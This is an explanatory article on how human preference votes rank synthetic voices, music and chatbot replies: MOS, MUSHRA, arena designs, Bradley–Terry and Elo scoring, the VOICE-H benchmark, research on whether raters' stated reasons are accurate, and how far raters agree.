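# Human preference votes on voice, music and tone: what they measure and how they train AI

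## What is being compared, and how votes become scores

In a human preference vote, a person compares the outputs of AI systems and says which they like better. Companies and researchers collect these votes on synthetic voices, generated songs and chatbot replies, because no instrument measures much of what people care about in a voice or a song. They turn the votes into public rankings. Many also use them to train a reward model, an AI model that predicts how people would vote, and then tune new voices or songs so that it predicts people will like them more. A rater is anyone who judges the outputs, whether a paid listener, an expert or a visitor to a website.

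TTS Arena is a public website that ranks text-to-speech (TTS) systems by votes. A visitor presses a button for a random line, such as "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks," and two unnamed systems, A and B, read it aloud. Under the rules on the site's *Voting* page, she must pick the one that "sounds more human" and cannot skip. The site shows the systems' names after she chooses. She might quickly pick B and, if asked why, say that A sounded flat.

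A referee who rejects a mathematical proof can point to the line where the argument fails, and anyone with the training can check that line. A programmer who prefers one program to another can produce an input that crashes the other. A complaint that a reading sounds "flat" can't be checked this way. An engineer could measure the pitch of both readings and find that A's varied more, and the visitor could still reasonably prefer B. Some complaints about audio can be checked; if A had said "canal", a transcript would show the mistake. But both systems will usually get the words right in a sentence this easy, and the vote then depends on something only the listener can report.

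### Ratings on a scale

For about twenty years, speech researchers have mostly asked listeners to rate one clip at a time. The mean opinion score (MOS) is the average of these ratings, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, traces its dominance to the first Blizzard Challenge, a text-to-speech competition held in 2005. Listeners typically hear short, isolated sentences and rate their "naturalness", a word that experimenters usually leave undefined. King thinks listeners are likely to confuse naturalness with audio quality.

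In *Diagnose, Then Refine* (2026), a paper on a text-to-speech system that finds and corrects its own errors, ten paid evaluators rated shuffled, unlabelled samples from 1 to 5 for naturalness and audio quality together. They gave separate marks for how well each sample followed instructions about emotion, pitch, speed, stress and pauses.

A MOS of 4.2 depends heavily on the test that produced it. *MUSHRA-1S* (2025) points out that what listeners rate as excellent changes as they hear better systems. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) describe how raters tend to use the whole scale regardless of how much the samples vary in quality. King concludes that readers should ignore any comparison between MOS values from different listening tests.

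Audio engineers have a finer format for judging compressed sound, MUSHRA (multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor), which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) standardised. Under the ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), the rater hears a labelled original recording alongside several processed versions, and scores each version from 0 to 100. The experimenters hide the original among those versions, along with at least two anchors, which are copies muffled by filtering out everything above 3.5 or 7 kilohertz. Clips should last about ten seconds, and raters should have experience of critical listening. Experimenters discard the ratings of anyone who scores the hidden original below 90 on more than 15% of items.

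That last rule suits compression, where a perfect copy is the best possible result. It suits synthetic speech less well, since a human recording is only one of many good ways to read a sentence, and a rater who finds it dull and scores it that way will break the rule. Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking MUSHRA*, ran the test with Hindi and Tamil listeners and then checked it against blind paired comparisons. In Hindi, the best of three systems averaged 67.7 and the human recordings 84.2. Fifteen listeners then compared the same system with the recordings without knowing which was which, on a scale from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). The average was −0.10, close to a draw. Varadhan and colleagues suspect that raters who can see which clip is the human reference mark the others down for differing from it. If so, the MUSHRA score mixes how good a voice sounds with how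 closely it resembles one recording.

### Pairs and arenas

In a pairwise comparison, a rater hears or reads two outputs and says which is better, sometimes with a tie allowed. The rater has no scale to interpret. According to TTS Arena's *Ranking* page, choosing the better of two clips is easier and more reliable than scoring one clip out of context. The drawback is the number of pairs. N systems make N(N−1)/2 pairs, so 7 systems make 21 and 18 make 153. King adds that pairwise comparisons give more clear-cut results than MOS but still don't allow comparisons between listening tests.

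*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest controlled speech study covered here. More than 1,900 native speakers of ten Indian languages made over 120,000 comparisons among seven text-to-speech systems. Candidates had to pass a listening test and justify their choices before they were trained as raters. For each pair, a rater chose A, B, "both good" or "both bad". The software locked that answer before showing six detailed questions about qualities such as expressiveness and noise, because the researchers wanted raters to make their overall choice before analysing it.

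An arena is a public website that collects blind pairwise votes from visitors and ranks models by them. In return, visitors use the systems for free. TTS Arena's *Introduction* presents this as a remedy for MOS tests with a small laboratory panel. In 2025, anyone could vote on TTS Arena without logging in, and the question was which voice was "more natural and engaging". Voters now need an account at least 30 days old, and a vote counts towards the ranking only if the line comes from the site's own pool and has not been used before. The question is now which voice sounds more human. The change of wording matters because a practised radio presenter, for example, is more engaging than most people but sounds less like an ordinary person talking.

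Two other speech arenas work differently. Design Arena's *Audio Realism Benchmark* also asks which clip sounds more human, but it includes human recordings of the same prompts so that its operators can count how often listeners pick a machine over a person. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis asks which voice listeners prefer. Its *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes two rankings. In one, each model uses voices its provider offers, matched for gender and accent. In the other, all models clone the same professionally recorded speakers, eight of them for English, so that a listener's liking for a particular speaker doesn't decide the vote. The firm also evens out loudness and allows no ties. Visitors to its public *Speech Arena* page must hear at least three seconds of each clip.

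Music follows the same pattern, with some complications. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) lists live arenas and large controlled preference studies among the current ways of judging generated music. Music Arena is the academic example. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon, Georgia Tech, Sony AI and LMArena built it with support from Sony AI, and *Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. A visitor types her own request. A language model screens it and determines whether it calls for singing, so that only suitable generators compete. The site waits until both tracks are ready, so that the faster generator has no advantage, and hides their lengths. After listening to at least four seconds of each, the visitor chooses A, B, "tie" or "both are bad", and may add comments. If she chooses A or B, she can download that track. The site also logs when she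 presses play and pause.

Kim and colleagues print one vote in full, on a request for a Celtic punk song about Music Arena itself. Track A ran for 192 seconds and track B for 30. The voter played about 49 seconds of A and all of B, according to the log, and chose A. The vote counts as a single win for A, although the voter commented that A's style "wasn't quite what I asked for" and praised B's lyrics as well as A's sound quality.

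Artificial Analysis also runs a music arena, but unlike most arenas, it does not base its ratings on public votes. Visitors can vote, but under the firm's *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, only votes from private evaluators it has vetted count toward the ratings. Most of its speech ratings come from a paid panel rather than the public. Arena scores therefore often do not reflect the general public's preferences.

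| Test | What the rater picks | Possible answers | Whose votes count |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTS Arena | The more human voice | A or B | Visitors with an account |
| Design Arena | The more human voice | A or B | Vetted native speakers |
| Artificial Analysis, speech | The preferred voice | A or B | Mostly a paid panel |
| Anand and colleagues | The better voice overall | A, B, both good, both bad | Trained native speakers |
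| Kim and colleagues, Music Arena | The preferred track | A, B, tie, both bad | Visitors |
| Artificial Analysis, music | The preferred track | A or B | Private evaluators |

### Four meanings of quality

"Quality" covers at least four things, so the model at the top of these rankings may not be the best in every sense, though readers tend to assume it is. For example, a voice that reads out medicine labels might charm most listeners and still misread "fifty" as "fifteen".

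Freedom from faults is the easiest of them to check. Artificial Analysis runs a pronunciation test, separate from its arena, in which every model reads the same sentences. Reviewers, usually three or more per clip, decide whether the model correctly pronounced marked stretches such as "6'2"", an email address, or "wound" when it describes a bandage. The score is the share of "yes" among the "yes" and "no" answers. Researchers also run synthetic speech through a speech recogniser and count the wrong words. This probably understates the faults because, as King notes, modern recognisers handle mispronunciations well. A low error count also doesn't show whether people would want to listen to the speech.

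A vote most directly measures popularity, or how many people like an output. But voice A can win 60% of the votes in very different ways. Every rater might find the two voices nearly equal and lean slightly towards A, or 60% of raters might always choose A while the other 40% cannot stand it. The ranking is the same in both cases, and only data on how much raters agree can distinguish them. The difference matters a lot to a company that must pick a single default voice.

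Votes can also concern how well a voice or song suits its purpose, but a short test shows little about whether it will do so over time. *An Evaluation Framework for Text-to-Speech Voice Reconstruction* (2026) concerns voices for people with disordered speech. Listeners were told that they were assessing a personalised communication aid, and compared sets of four clips, one of them the speaker's own recording. The winner depended on the question. A system called StyleTTS2 came first for intelligibility, but only IndexTTS2 and Qwen3-TTS ranked above the recordings for how well the system had reconstructed the person's voice. These listeners spent about twenty minutes on the task, whereas the owner of such a voice might speak through it for years. Similarly, evaluators of music for Artificial Analysis must hear ten seconds of tracks that last about three minutes, which shows little about whether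 anyone would play the song again next month.

Expert judgement is the remaining sense. An experienced listener may be able to trace a fault to the part of the system that caused it. But most of these experts are the system's own developers, and King observes that researchers seldom report such judgements because developers are biased listeners. Experts are also not always stricter than other listeners. In the 2019 Blizzard Challenge, the speech experts rated one system as natural as recorded speech, but other groups of listeners did not.

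None of the four meanings is the true one. For an audiobook app, popularity may be most of what matters. Problems arise when people use evidence for one meaning as evidence for another.

### From votes to scores

A table of wins and losses among many systems is hard to read, especially when some pairs have met more often than others. Most of the projects above therefore fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system one score, s, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often one beats the other:

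P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. To fit the model, a computer searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. With only two systems, the difference in scores can be calculated by hand. If A wins 64 of 100 votes, the odds are 64 to 36, and the difference is the natural logarithm of 64/36, about 0.575. With many systems, each vote can affect all the scores, so two models that have never been compared directly can still be placed on the same scale through the opponents they share.

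Arenas usually publish these scores on the Elo scale, familiar from chess. Multiplying s by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts it to Elo points R, and the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(RA − RB)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead is expected to win 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%, of decisive votes. A 400-point lead gives about 91%, and a 2-point lead about 50.3%. In *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, a recent Artificial Analysis ranking of songs with vocals, Suno v6 scored 1144 and the smaller v6-mini scored 1132. On the standard scale, that 12-point difference means listeners would choose the larger model about 51.7% of the time.

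Small leads also take many votes to establish. By the usual 95% standard, about 50 direct votes are enough to distinguish a true share of 64% from an even split. For a true share of 50.3%, it takes more than 100,000. Votes against shared opponents help, but not enough to make a two-point lead meaningful in a study of ordinary size. To keep new models from ranking high by luck, TTS Arena requires 100 votes before listing a model and sorts models by the lower end of their confidence interval. It also pulls the scores of little-tested models slightly towards the average, since a model that had won every vote would otherwise have an infinite score.

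Only the differences between scores within a ranking are meaningful. TTS Arena centres its scores on 1500, while Artificial Analysis fixes one speech model at 1000 in each ranking, so a score of 1100 on one site can't be compared with 1100 on the other. No score marks the point at which a voice becomes good enough, so five poor voices and five excellent ones could receive the same scores. An answer such as "both are bad" does indicate absolute quality, but the basic formula can't use it.

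The model also assumes that all the systems lie along a single line, which may not be true of people's tastes. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the model implies that A will beat C 76% of the time. But listeners might prefer A to B for its warmth, B to C for its clarity, and C to A for its pace. No set of scores can represent that cycle, so the fitted scores will be a compromise. They are best read as a summary of many votes by a particular group of raters on particular prompts.

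### VOICE-H, the running example

VOICE-H, a TTS benchmark run by Askable Labs (2026), combines most of these elements, and Askable Labs publishes enough detail to follow a vote through each stage. It launched the benchmark in July 2026 with nine models and last updated it on October 13. The English study now covers 17 TTS models and a set of human recordings. The human recordings ranked ninth of the 18 in overall preference.

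The organisers chose 100 clips from different speakers in a collection of more than 40,000 user interviews. Each clip lasts between ten seconds and three minutes and has someone talking with some feeling, for instance about a frustration. Each model read the transcript, and the original clip competed as the human entry. The clips are longer and more emotional than the short sentences of a MOS test. The human entries were recorded in whatever conditions the speakers had, but they compete against clean synthetic audio.

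The raters were 725 people from Askable Labs' own panel. They took part in 901 sessions, since some returned for later rounds. In each session, a rater worked on a single prompt and judged 15 to 20 pairs. The side on which each model appeared was random. For each pair, the rater assessed naturalness, accuracy, and emotion and tone, then gave an overall preference on a five-point scale from "strongly prefer A" through a tie to "strongly prefer B". Raters also explained their choices in writing, which produced 14,723 comments.

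Eighteen entries make 153 pairs, or 15,300 comparisons across 100 prompts, of which 15,217 passed quality checks. The plan was therefore to have each pair judged once on each prompt. This spreads the judgements widely, but no two raters compared the same two clips, so there is no direct measure of how often they would have agreed. The models were also added in three rounds, and the last round repeated no earlier pair. Askable Labs pools all the votes on the assumption that earlier ones still hold, which can't be tested directly with this data.

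VOICE-H scores come from a version of the Bradley–Terry model that takes the strength of each preference into account, so the percentages above are only approximate for VOICE-H. In the October ranking, ElevenLabs's Eleven v4 had 1,109.1 points and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS had 1,107.1. When the analysts redrew the sample of raters many times, that 2.0-point lead ranged from −24.3 to 31.7, which corresponds to Eleven v4 winning about 46% to 55% of decisive votes. Two more models were close enough behind that Askable Labs named no single winner.

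## What raters can say about why they chose

Askable Labs asked its VOICE-H raters to explain their votes, but people can be sure which voice they like and still be wrong about why, so the explanations aren't a reliable list of causes. The TTS Arena visitor who picked B said that A sounded flat. Perhaps A's pitch hardly moved, and she would have voted the other way if A had been livelier. Or perhaps she preferred B because it was slightly louder, and said "flat" because people often say that about synthetic voices. Her answer would be the same in either case, so we can't tell from the wording whether her reason was correct. Another visitor might have said only that B was "just better", which is easier to recognize as uninformative.

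### The case against trusting reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made the classic case for doubting people's explanations of their own judgements. They reviewed experiments in which researchers had manipulated an influence, and so knew whether it had mattered, and found that participants' accounts of what had mattered were often wrong. They concluded that people explain a judgement by drawing on a general theory of what would plausibly cause it, rather than by inspecting the process that led to it. Such explanations are right only when the true influence happens to be noticeable and plausible.

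In a well-known experiment, 52 shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was of the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when interviewers asked about it directly, nearly all of them denied that it had made any difference.

Another of their experiments comes closer to rating voices. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who spoke English with a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half coldly, but his accent was the same in both versions. Most of those who saw the warm version found the accent attractive, and most of those who saw the cold one found it irritating. The second group insisted that the accent had made them dislike the teacher, when their dislike had actually affected how they heard the accent.

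The shoppers in the stocking experiment may have told the truth. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people who are used to shopping around hold off on the first things they see and favour the later ones. If a shopper examines four pairs in turn and comes to believe that the fourth is the finest, she does choose it for its quality, as she says, even though its position helped produce that belief. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related objection, that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, which is the proper object of introspection. The shopper may therefore know her own reasons, but her answer would still mislead a manufacturer into thinking that the fourth pair was better made.

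Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, objected that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research was selective and that participants might have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves conceded that shoppers might deny an effect of position to avoid looking silly. They had also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they add that their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. Their experiments therefore show that people sometimes give confident but mistaken reasons for ordinary judgements, but not how often they do so.

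In 1977, Wilson and Nisbett held that even people's correct reports of why they acted came from general theories and not from introspection. Wilson later accepted, in the Association for Psychological Science's *To Know Thyself, Turn to Science*, that people have privileged information about why they act as they do, but thought it gave them little advantage over strangers. In the research he described, participants judged how strongly things like sleep and the weather predicted their moods, and were right about some and wrong about others. A separate group of students gave much the same answers when they guessed how these things affect people's moods on average.

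### What happens when the choice is swapped

The debate stalled, partly because nobody could say what a genuine report of a reason would look like. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, got around this by asking people to explain choices they had never made. Participants looked at photographs of two women and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then slid that photograph across the table, face down, and the participant picked it up and explained the choice. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to swap in the other photograph. Failing to notice the swap is called choice blindness.

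*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in the first such experiment, published in 2005, objected on the spot to only 13% of the swaps. Counting everyone who later claimed to have noticed brings the figure to 26% at most. Johansson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people and compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of swapped ones. They tested more than 30 features of the language, such as specificity, emotion and certainty. None of the differences was statistically significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons, although similar methods readily separated men's explanations from women's. Some explanations fitted only the wrong face. One participant who had chosen a dark-haired woman said "I love blondes". Detail and confidence in a rater's comment are therefore poor signs that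 it is true.

The effect extends to taste and smell. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) set up a stall in a Swedish supermarket and told 180 shoppers it was a quality check of the store's jam and tea. Each shopper tasted and rated two jams, then said which she preferred. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a divider in the middle, with a different jam in each half. Before the shopper took a second spoonful from the jar she had chosen, an experimenter secretly turned both jars upside down, so she got the jam she had rejected and explained why she liked it better. The tea test worked the same way, except that shoppers smelled the teas.

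Shoppers objected immediately in about 14% of the swapped trials. Hall and colleagues also counted shoppers who later claimed to have noticed, or who only remarked that the sample seemed stronger or sweeter the second time, but even then only a third of the swaps were detected. Shoppers missed at least half of the swaps even between jams as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Those who missed a swap were as confident in their choice as shoppers who had been given the jam they chose.

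In an experiment published in 2013, 100 people heard three pairs of voices and decided which voice in each pair sounded more sympathetic or more criminal. After each choice, they heard the chosen voice again and matched it to a face, but on the second trial the experimenters played the rejected voice instead. Only 19% of listeners noticed at once, and another 10% said afterwards that they had noticed. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a speech arena. But unfamiliar voices are hard to remember, so some listeners may have forgotten which was which.

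In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the same trick on people comparing chatbot replies. Fifty paid raters each judged 20 pairs, and for four of them, the page asking raters to justify their choice showed the rejected reply as the chosen one. The raters objected to 9% of the 200 swaps. One rater had picked a reply that explained how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, and the rater praised its "specific and accurate information". Some justifications still matched the reply the rater had originally picked, and others were too vague to trace to either.

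The experiment shows that a sensible justification is weak evidence that a rater remembers her reason for a vote, or that she had one. Wu takes the result as a sign that the votes themselves are unstable, but the experiment doesn't show that directly, because the raters had voted before the swap and a real arena doesn't switch the replies.

People may also notice more than they report. Grassi and colleagues point out that these experiments never ask participants to report mistakes, and that someone who suspects a trick may be reluctant to say so. They tested 64 people across two computer versions, one with photographs and one with faces, and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the participant objected. After the experiment, participants also identified swaps they had not mentioned at the time. The researchers conclude that most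 of the "blindness" is reluctance to speak up.

A wider pupil shows that something registered, but not that the participant knew what had changed. In the photograph version, people also guessed which picture had scored higher in a contest, which is not quite the same as choosing a favourite. If Grassi and colleagues are right, their participants knew that the picture was wrong and still gave reasons for choosing it. Reasons made up out of politeness are no more useful to someone relying on written comments than reasons given in sincere confusion.

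A false belief about one choice can carry over to the next. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) had 40 people choose between pairs of faces, explain some of their choices and rate the faces. In some trials, the chosen face was secretly swapped for the other before participants explained their choice. They then chose from the same pairs again, with no swaps. Participants picked the same face again 93.3% of the time after an ordinary trial, but returned to their original choice only 56.6% of the time after a swap. When they had missed the swap, the figure was 43.8%, so they picked the face they had first rejected more often than not. It is unclear whether arguing for the wrong face or believing they had chosen it changed their minds, because participants had done both.

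Results like this suggest that people partly make up their preferences as they go along. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the votes used to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It places raters' answers on a spectrum from real preferences to responses from people who hold no opinion. On TTS Arena, which has no tie button, a visitor with no opinion must still pick A or B, and could probably produce a reason if asked.

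### Reasons asked for before the choice

In the swap experiments, people gave their reasons after choosing. Asking for reasons beforehand can change the choice. In Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), 49 students evaluated brands of strawberry jam. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert ratings than students who did not. In a second study, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than a control group's. Wilson and Schooler think analysing reasons can draw attention to the wrong criteria, while rating many attributes makes the options seem more alike.

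Expert ratings are a doubtful standard for someone else's taste in jam. The "expert opinion" on the courses came from students' course evaluations, so it was closer to popularity than to expertise. Wilson came to share this doubt. Two years later, he and his co-authors asked "what is the harm?" if the experts prefer one brand and we prefer another. For synthetic speech, an expert can fairly judge whether a voice dropped a consonant, but not whether a listener ought to enjoy it.

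In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) therefore used the chooser's own standard. They showed 43 female students two art posters, a Monet and a Van Gogh, and three humorous ones, mostly of cats. About half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest, the control group, wrote about their studies and career plans. Each student then privately chose a poster to take home. In the control group, 20 of 21 took an art poster, compared with 14 of the 22 who had given reasons.

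About three weeks later, an experimenter called the students and asked whether they had kept the poster and hung it up, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. Students who had given reasons were about half a standard deviation less satisfied than those who hadn't. Wilson and colleagues suggest that it is easier to say something nice about a funny cat than to say what is good about a Monet. The students' ratings closely followed the reasons they had just written down, but once those reasons faded, their usual taste returned. The effect seemed weaker among students who had taken more art courses, although the groups were small.

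Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that psychologists have given the unconscious far too much credit in explaining choices. In the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, they accept that introspection can sometimes hurt but question whether this is evidence of an unconscious influence. It need not be, because introspection can change someone's reason for a choice even if she is aware of her reason both before and after. A student might know that she likes the Monet because it is calm, then give the cat poster's joke more weight after writing half a page about each poster.

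The samples were also small by current standards. A later experiment on judging other people, which Newell and Shanks discuss, had a similar result to the jam study. But by 2009 several teams had failed to reproduce a bolder claim, that people make better complex decisions when something distracts them from thinking. There is stronger evidence that giving reasons can change a choice than that it makes the choice worse. A changed choice matters in a preference vote even if it is no worse, because the organisers want to know what people would have chosen if nobody had asked them why.

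### What written comments can establish

The 14,723 VOICE-H comments are a good record of what raters notice and how they describe it, which a developer couldn't learn from the votes alone. The most common complaint, made 2,066 times, was that a voice sounded robotic. Raters also complained about flat delivery 1,128 times, the wrong emotion 500 times and too much emotion 452 times.

Comments can also show that a word refers to something in the audio. Askable Labs searched the comments for words such as "sultry" and "breathy" and found them in 179 comparisons. Sonic 3.5, a system from the company Cartesia, was one of the two voices in 80 of those. Each of the 18 entries took part in about 11% of all comparisons, so by chance Sonic 3.5 would have appeared in about 20 of the 179. Raters knew the voices only as A and B, so something about how Sonic 3.5 sounds evidently brings these words to mind.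 These counts don't show whether that quality gains or loses votes, and raters disagreed about whether they liked it.

Some stated reasons are easy to check. If a rater says a word was missing, a transcript will show whether she is right. People also tend to report noticeable, plausible causes like this one correctly. Raters counted wrong or missing words against the system in 255 of 326 mentions. They were more forgiving of mispronunciations, which they excused in 274 of 609 mentions.

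Raters' comments about how a speaker sounds can mislead. Askable Labs reports that several raters thought a human speaker was reading aloud, and one complained that the speaker was "obviously reading something". The complaint may describe the rater's impression well, but it is wrong about the speaker, because the recordings came from interviews in which people talked about their own experiences, often in a matter-of-fact tone.

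The counts also don't show whether a complaint decided the vote. When raters criticised the sound quality of a human recording, it lost 138 of 180 comparisons. Poor sound probably did lose it votes. But a rater who has just chosen B and has to write something will look for faults in A, and like the students who watched the cold teacher, she may find them because she dislikes the voice. Askable Labs' weights for overall preference (46% for emotion and tone, 35% for naturalness and 19% for accuracy) have the same problem, because they come from correlations between scores that the same person gave at the same sitting.

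Some influences on raters' choices may never appear in their comments. The sample on the right won 53.9% of decisive votes in VOICE-H, although the software randomly assigned the systems to sides. None of the five findings that Askable Labs draws from the comments is about which side a sample was on. The raters resembled the stocking shoppers, though their bias was weaker.

Measuring the audio doesn't always show why people prefer a recording either. *Perceptual (but not acoustic) features predict singing voice preferences* describes two experiments with 96 unaccompanied performances by 16 highly trained female singers. In the first, 326 people in the United States rated how much they liked each performance, from 1 to 9. Neither a small set of standard audio measurements nor a set of nearly 300 predicted these ratings well.

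In the second, 42 listeners in Germany rated the same performances for liking and on ten descriptive scales, such as "out of tune" to "in tune" and "thin" to "full". These descriptions explained 43% of the variation in liking. The most useful were pitch accuracy, resonance and how soft or hard the start of the notes sounded. But the listeners hardly agreed on the descriptions. Their ratings of tuning, breathiness and vibrato matched the measured sound anywhere from not at all to moderately, depending on the listener.

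This could mean that listeners hear different things in the same recording, and like or dislike it accordingly. In that case, "out of tune" might accurately describe what one listener heard, even if a pitch meter shows the singer was in tune. It could also mean that listeners who dislike a singer rate her tuning lower as a result, much as the students marked down the teacher's accent. The 43% figure fits both explanations, because the same listeners said how much they liked the singing and described it.

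### How to test a stated reason

To settle whether A lost the vote because it was flat, researchers would have to make A less flat, change nothing else, and see whether people vote differently. Nisbett and Wilson tested people's reasons this way in 1977. They gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read the full scene, and others read versions that lacked a description of the baby's messy crib, a description of the baby, or both. The crib passage made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact.

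For the flat voice, an experimenter would use software to widen A's pitch range while keeping the words, speed and loudness the same. One group of new raters would compare the original A with B, and another would compare the edited A with B, in random order and without knowing about the edit. If A wins 40% of the votes in the first group and 50% in the second, flatness was losing it votes. With about 390 votes in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. If A's share stays at 40%, either flatness was the wrong explanation or the edit didn't make the voice sound livelier. To rule out the second possibility, a separate set of listeners should first confirm that the edited voice sounds livelier.

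This would show what moves raters on average. To test whether individual raters know their own reasons, the experimenter could bring back people who had rejected A for being flat and people who had rejected it for another stated reason, then play the edited version to half of each group and the original to the other half. If the edit wins back as many votes in both groups, the complaint about flatness doesn't show that flatness mattered more to the people who made it. Their complaint would be a reasonable guess about listeners in general, which is roughly what Wilson would expect.

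Researchers have run the simpler kind of experiment on loudness and a few other features, but many of the words raters use are harder to test. No single control in an audio editor makes a voice "warmer" without also changing several other things, and an edit that leaves audible traces could lose votes for that reason alone.

### When to ask

Asking for reasons after a vote can't change that vote, but it can affect later ones. Once a VOICE-H rater has written that one voice was flat, she may listen for flatness in the rest of her session. Asking before the vote is riskier. VOICE-H raters give their three category scores first, much like the students who rated every attribute of every course. They may then base their overall preference partly on those scores and neglect whatever the scores leave out, such as whether they would want to hear the voice again. Anand and colleagues avoided this,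 at least within each pair, by locking the overall vote before showing the detailed questions.

Asking raters for reasons before they choose makes sense when the aim is to find faults. Someone checking a voice that reads out medicine labels should be thinking about accuracy, and it helps if that makes her less responsive to charm. Raters who only need to say which voice they like should probably choose first. Wilson and colleagues report that attending to a feeling without trying to explain it does not disrupt people's attitudes the way analysing reasons does.

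The jam, course and poster experiments did not involve sound, so applying their results to voice ratings is an extrapolation. An arena could run a simple test of whether the results carry over. It would ask a random half of its visitors for reasons before they vote, let all visitors use the voice they picked in their own reading app, and check a month later which group had switched voices more often.

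## How far raters agree with one another and with themselves

When 60% of votes favor voice A over voice B, every rater may be picking A 60% of the time at random, or 60% of raters may always pick A and the rest always pick B. A company can use either voice in its app if the votes are mostly noise, but it should offer both if they reflect differences in taste.

Two people agree about equally often in a noisy group, where each person picks A with probability 0.6, and in a divided group, where 60% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B. In the noisy group, two people both pick A with probability 0.6 × 0.6 and both pick B with probability 0.4 × 0.4, so they agree 52% of the time. In the divided group, two people chosen at random agree if they prefer the same option, which also happens about 52% of the time. Having the same person vote on the same pair again reveals the difference,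 because she repeats her choice 52% of the time in the noisy group and 100% of the time in the divided one.

Most real groups probably fall in between. If each person has her own probability p of choosing A, people agree with themselves more often than with one another, and the gap is twice the variance of p across the group. Suppose half the group picks A 80% of the time and the other half picks it 40% of the time. A still gets 60% of the votes, and two people still agree 52% of the time. But a person who votes twice on the same pair agrees with herself 60% of the time on average. The extra 8 percentage points come from differences in taste.

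Neither VOICE-H nor TTS Arena counts repeat votes by the same person on the same clips, so neither can compare how often raters agree with themselves and with one another. An arena could measure self-agreement by playing some visitors the same pair again a few days later, with the order swapped so that a habit of picking the second clip isn't mistaken for a preference. About 400 repeats from different visitors would give the self-agreement rate to within 5 percentage points.

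### What a single rating is worth

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, measured agreement among people who read chatbot replies and people who heard the same replies read aloud. They took 100 exchanges from PRISM, a collection of conversations between people and 21 language models, and kept two competing replies to each prompt. A text-to-speech system called Kokoro read every reply in the same neutral voice, so raters were comparing what the replies said. The results may not carry over to comparisons between voices.

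The researchers recruited 106 people in the United States and randomly assigned half to read the exchanges and half to listen to them. Twelve failed an attention check that paired a sensible reply with a nonsensical one. The other 94 judged up to 20 exchanges each, which gave every reply eight to ten ratings. For each reply, a rater moved a slider from 1 ("terrible") to 100 ("perfect") without seeing the number, and then chose A, B or a tie. Listeners had to play each clip to the end at least once. Listeners spent an average of 136 seconds on each exchange and readers spent 79, but the two groups found the task about equally difficult.

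The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variation in ratings that comes from the items rated and not from the raters or chance. For a single rater, it is:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + remaining variance)

Rater variance arises because some people generally give higher marks than others. On one set of 30 prompts, the audio ratings had an item variance of 108.6, a rater variance of 163.5 and a remaining variance of 356.8, so the ICC (the item variance divided by the total) was 108.6/628.9, or about .17. Over all 100 prompts, the ICC was .312 for audio and .241 for text. The difference was not statistically significant, so listening did not make people noticeably less reliable than reading.

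With an ICC of .312, less than a third of the variation in individual ratings comes from the replies themselves. Averaging several raters improves on this, because the item variance stays the same while the other two parts shrink in proportion to the number of raters, k. If r is the ICC for one rater, the ICC for the average of k raters follows from the Spearman–Brown formula:

ICC of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

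For audio, three raters give a reliability of about .58, and nine give about .80. The listening panel averaged 9.2 raters per reply and reached .806, which researchers conventionally call good. The reading panel reached .738, just below the range for that label. Reaching .90 for audio would take about 20 raters, so each further gain requires more raters than the last.

The same formula shows that an average can be reliable even when raters disagree a lot. If the ICC for one rater were only .05, the average of 100 raters would still have a reliability of .84. A large arena can therefore produce a stable ranking from people whose tastes have little in common.

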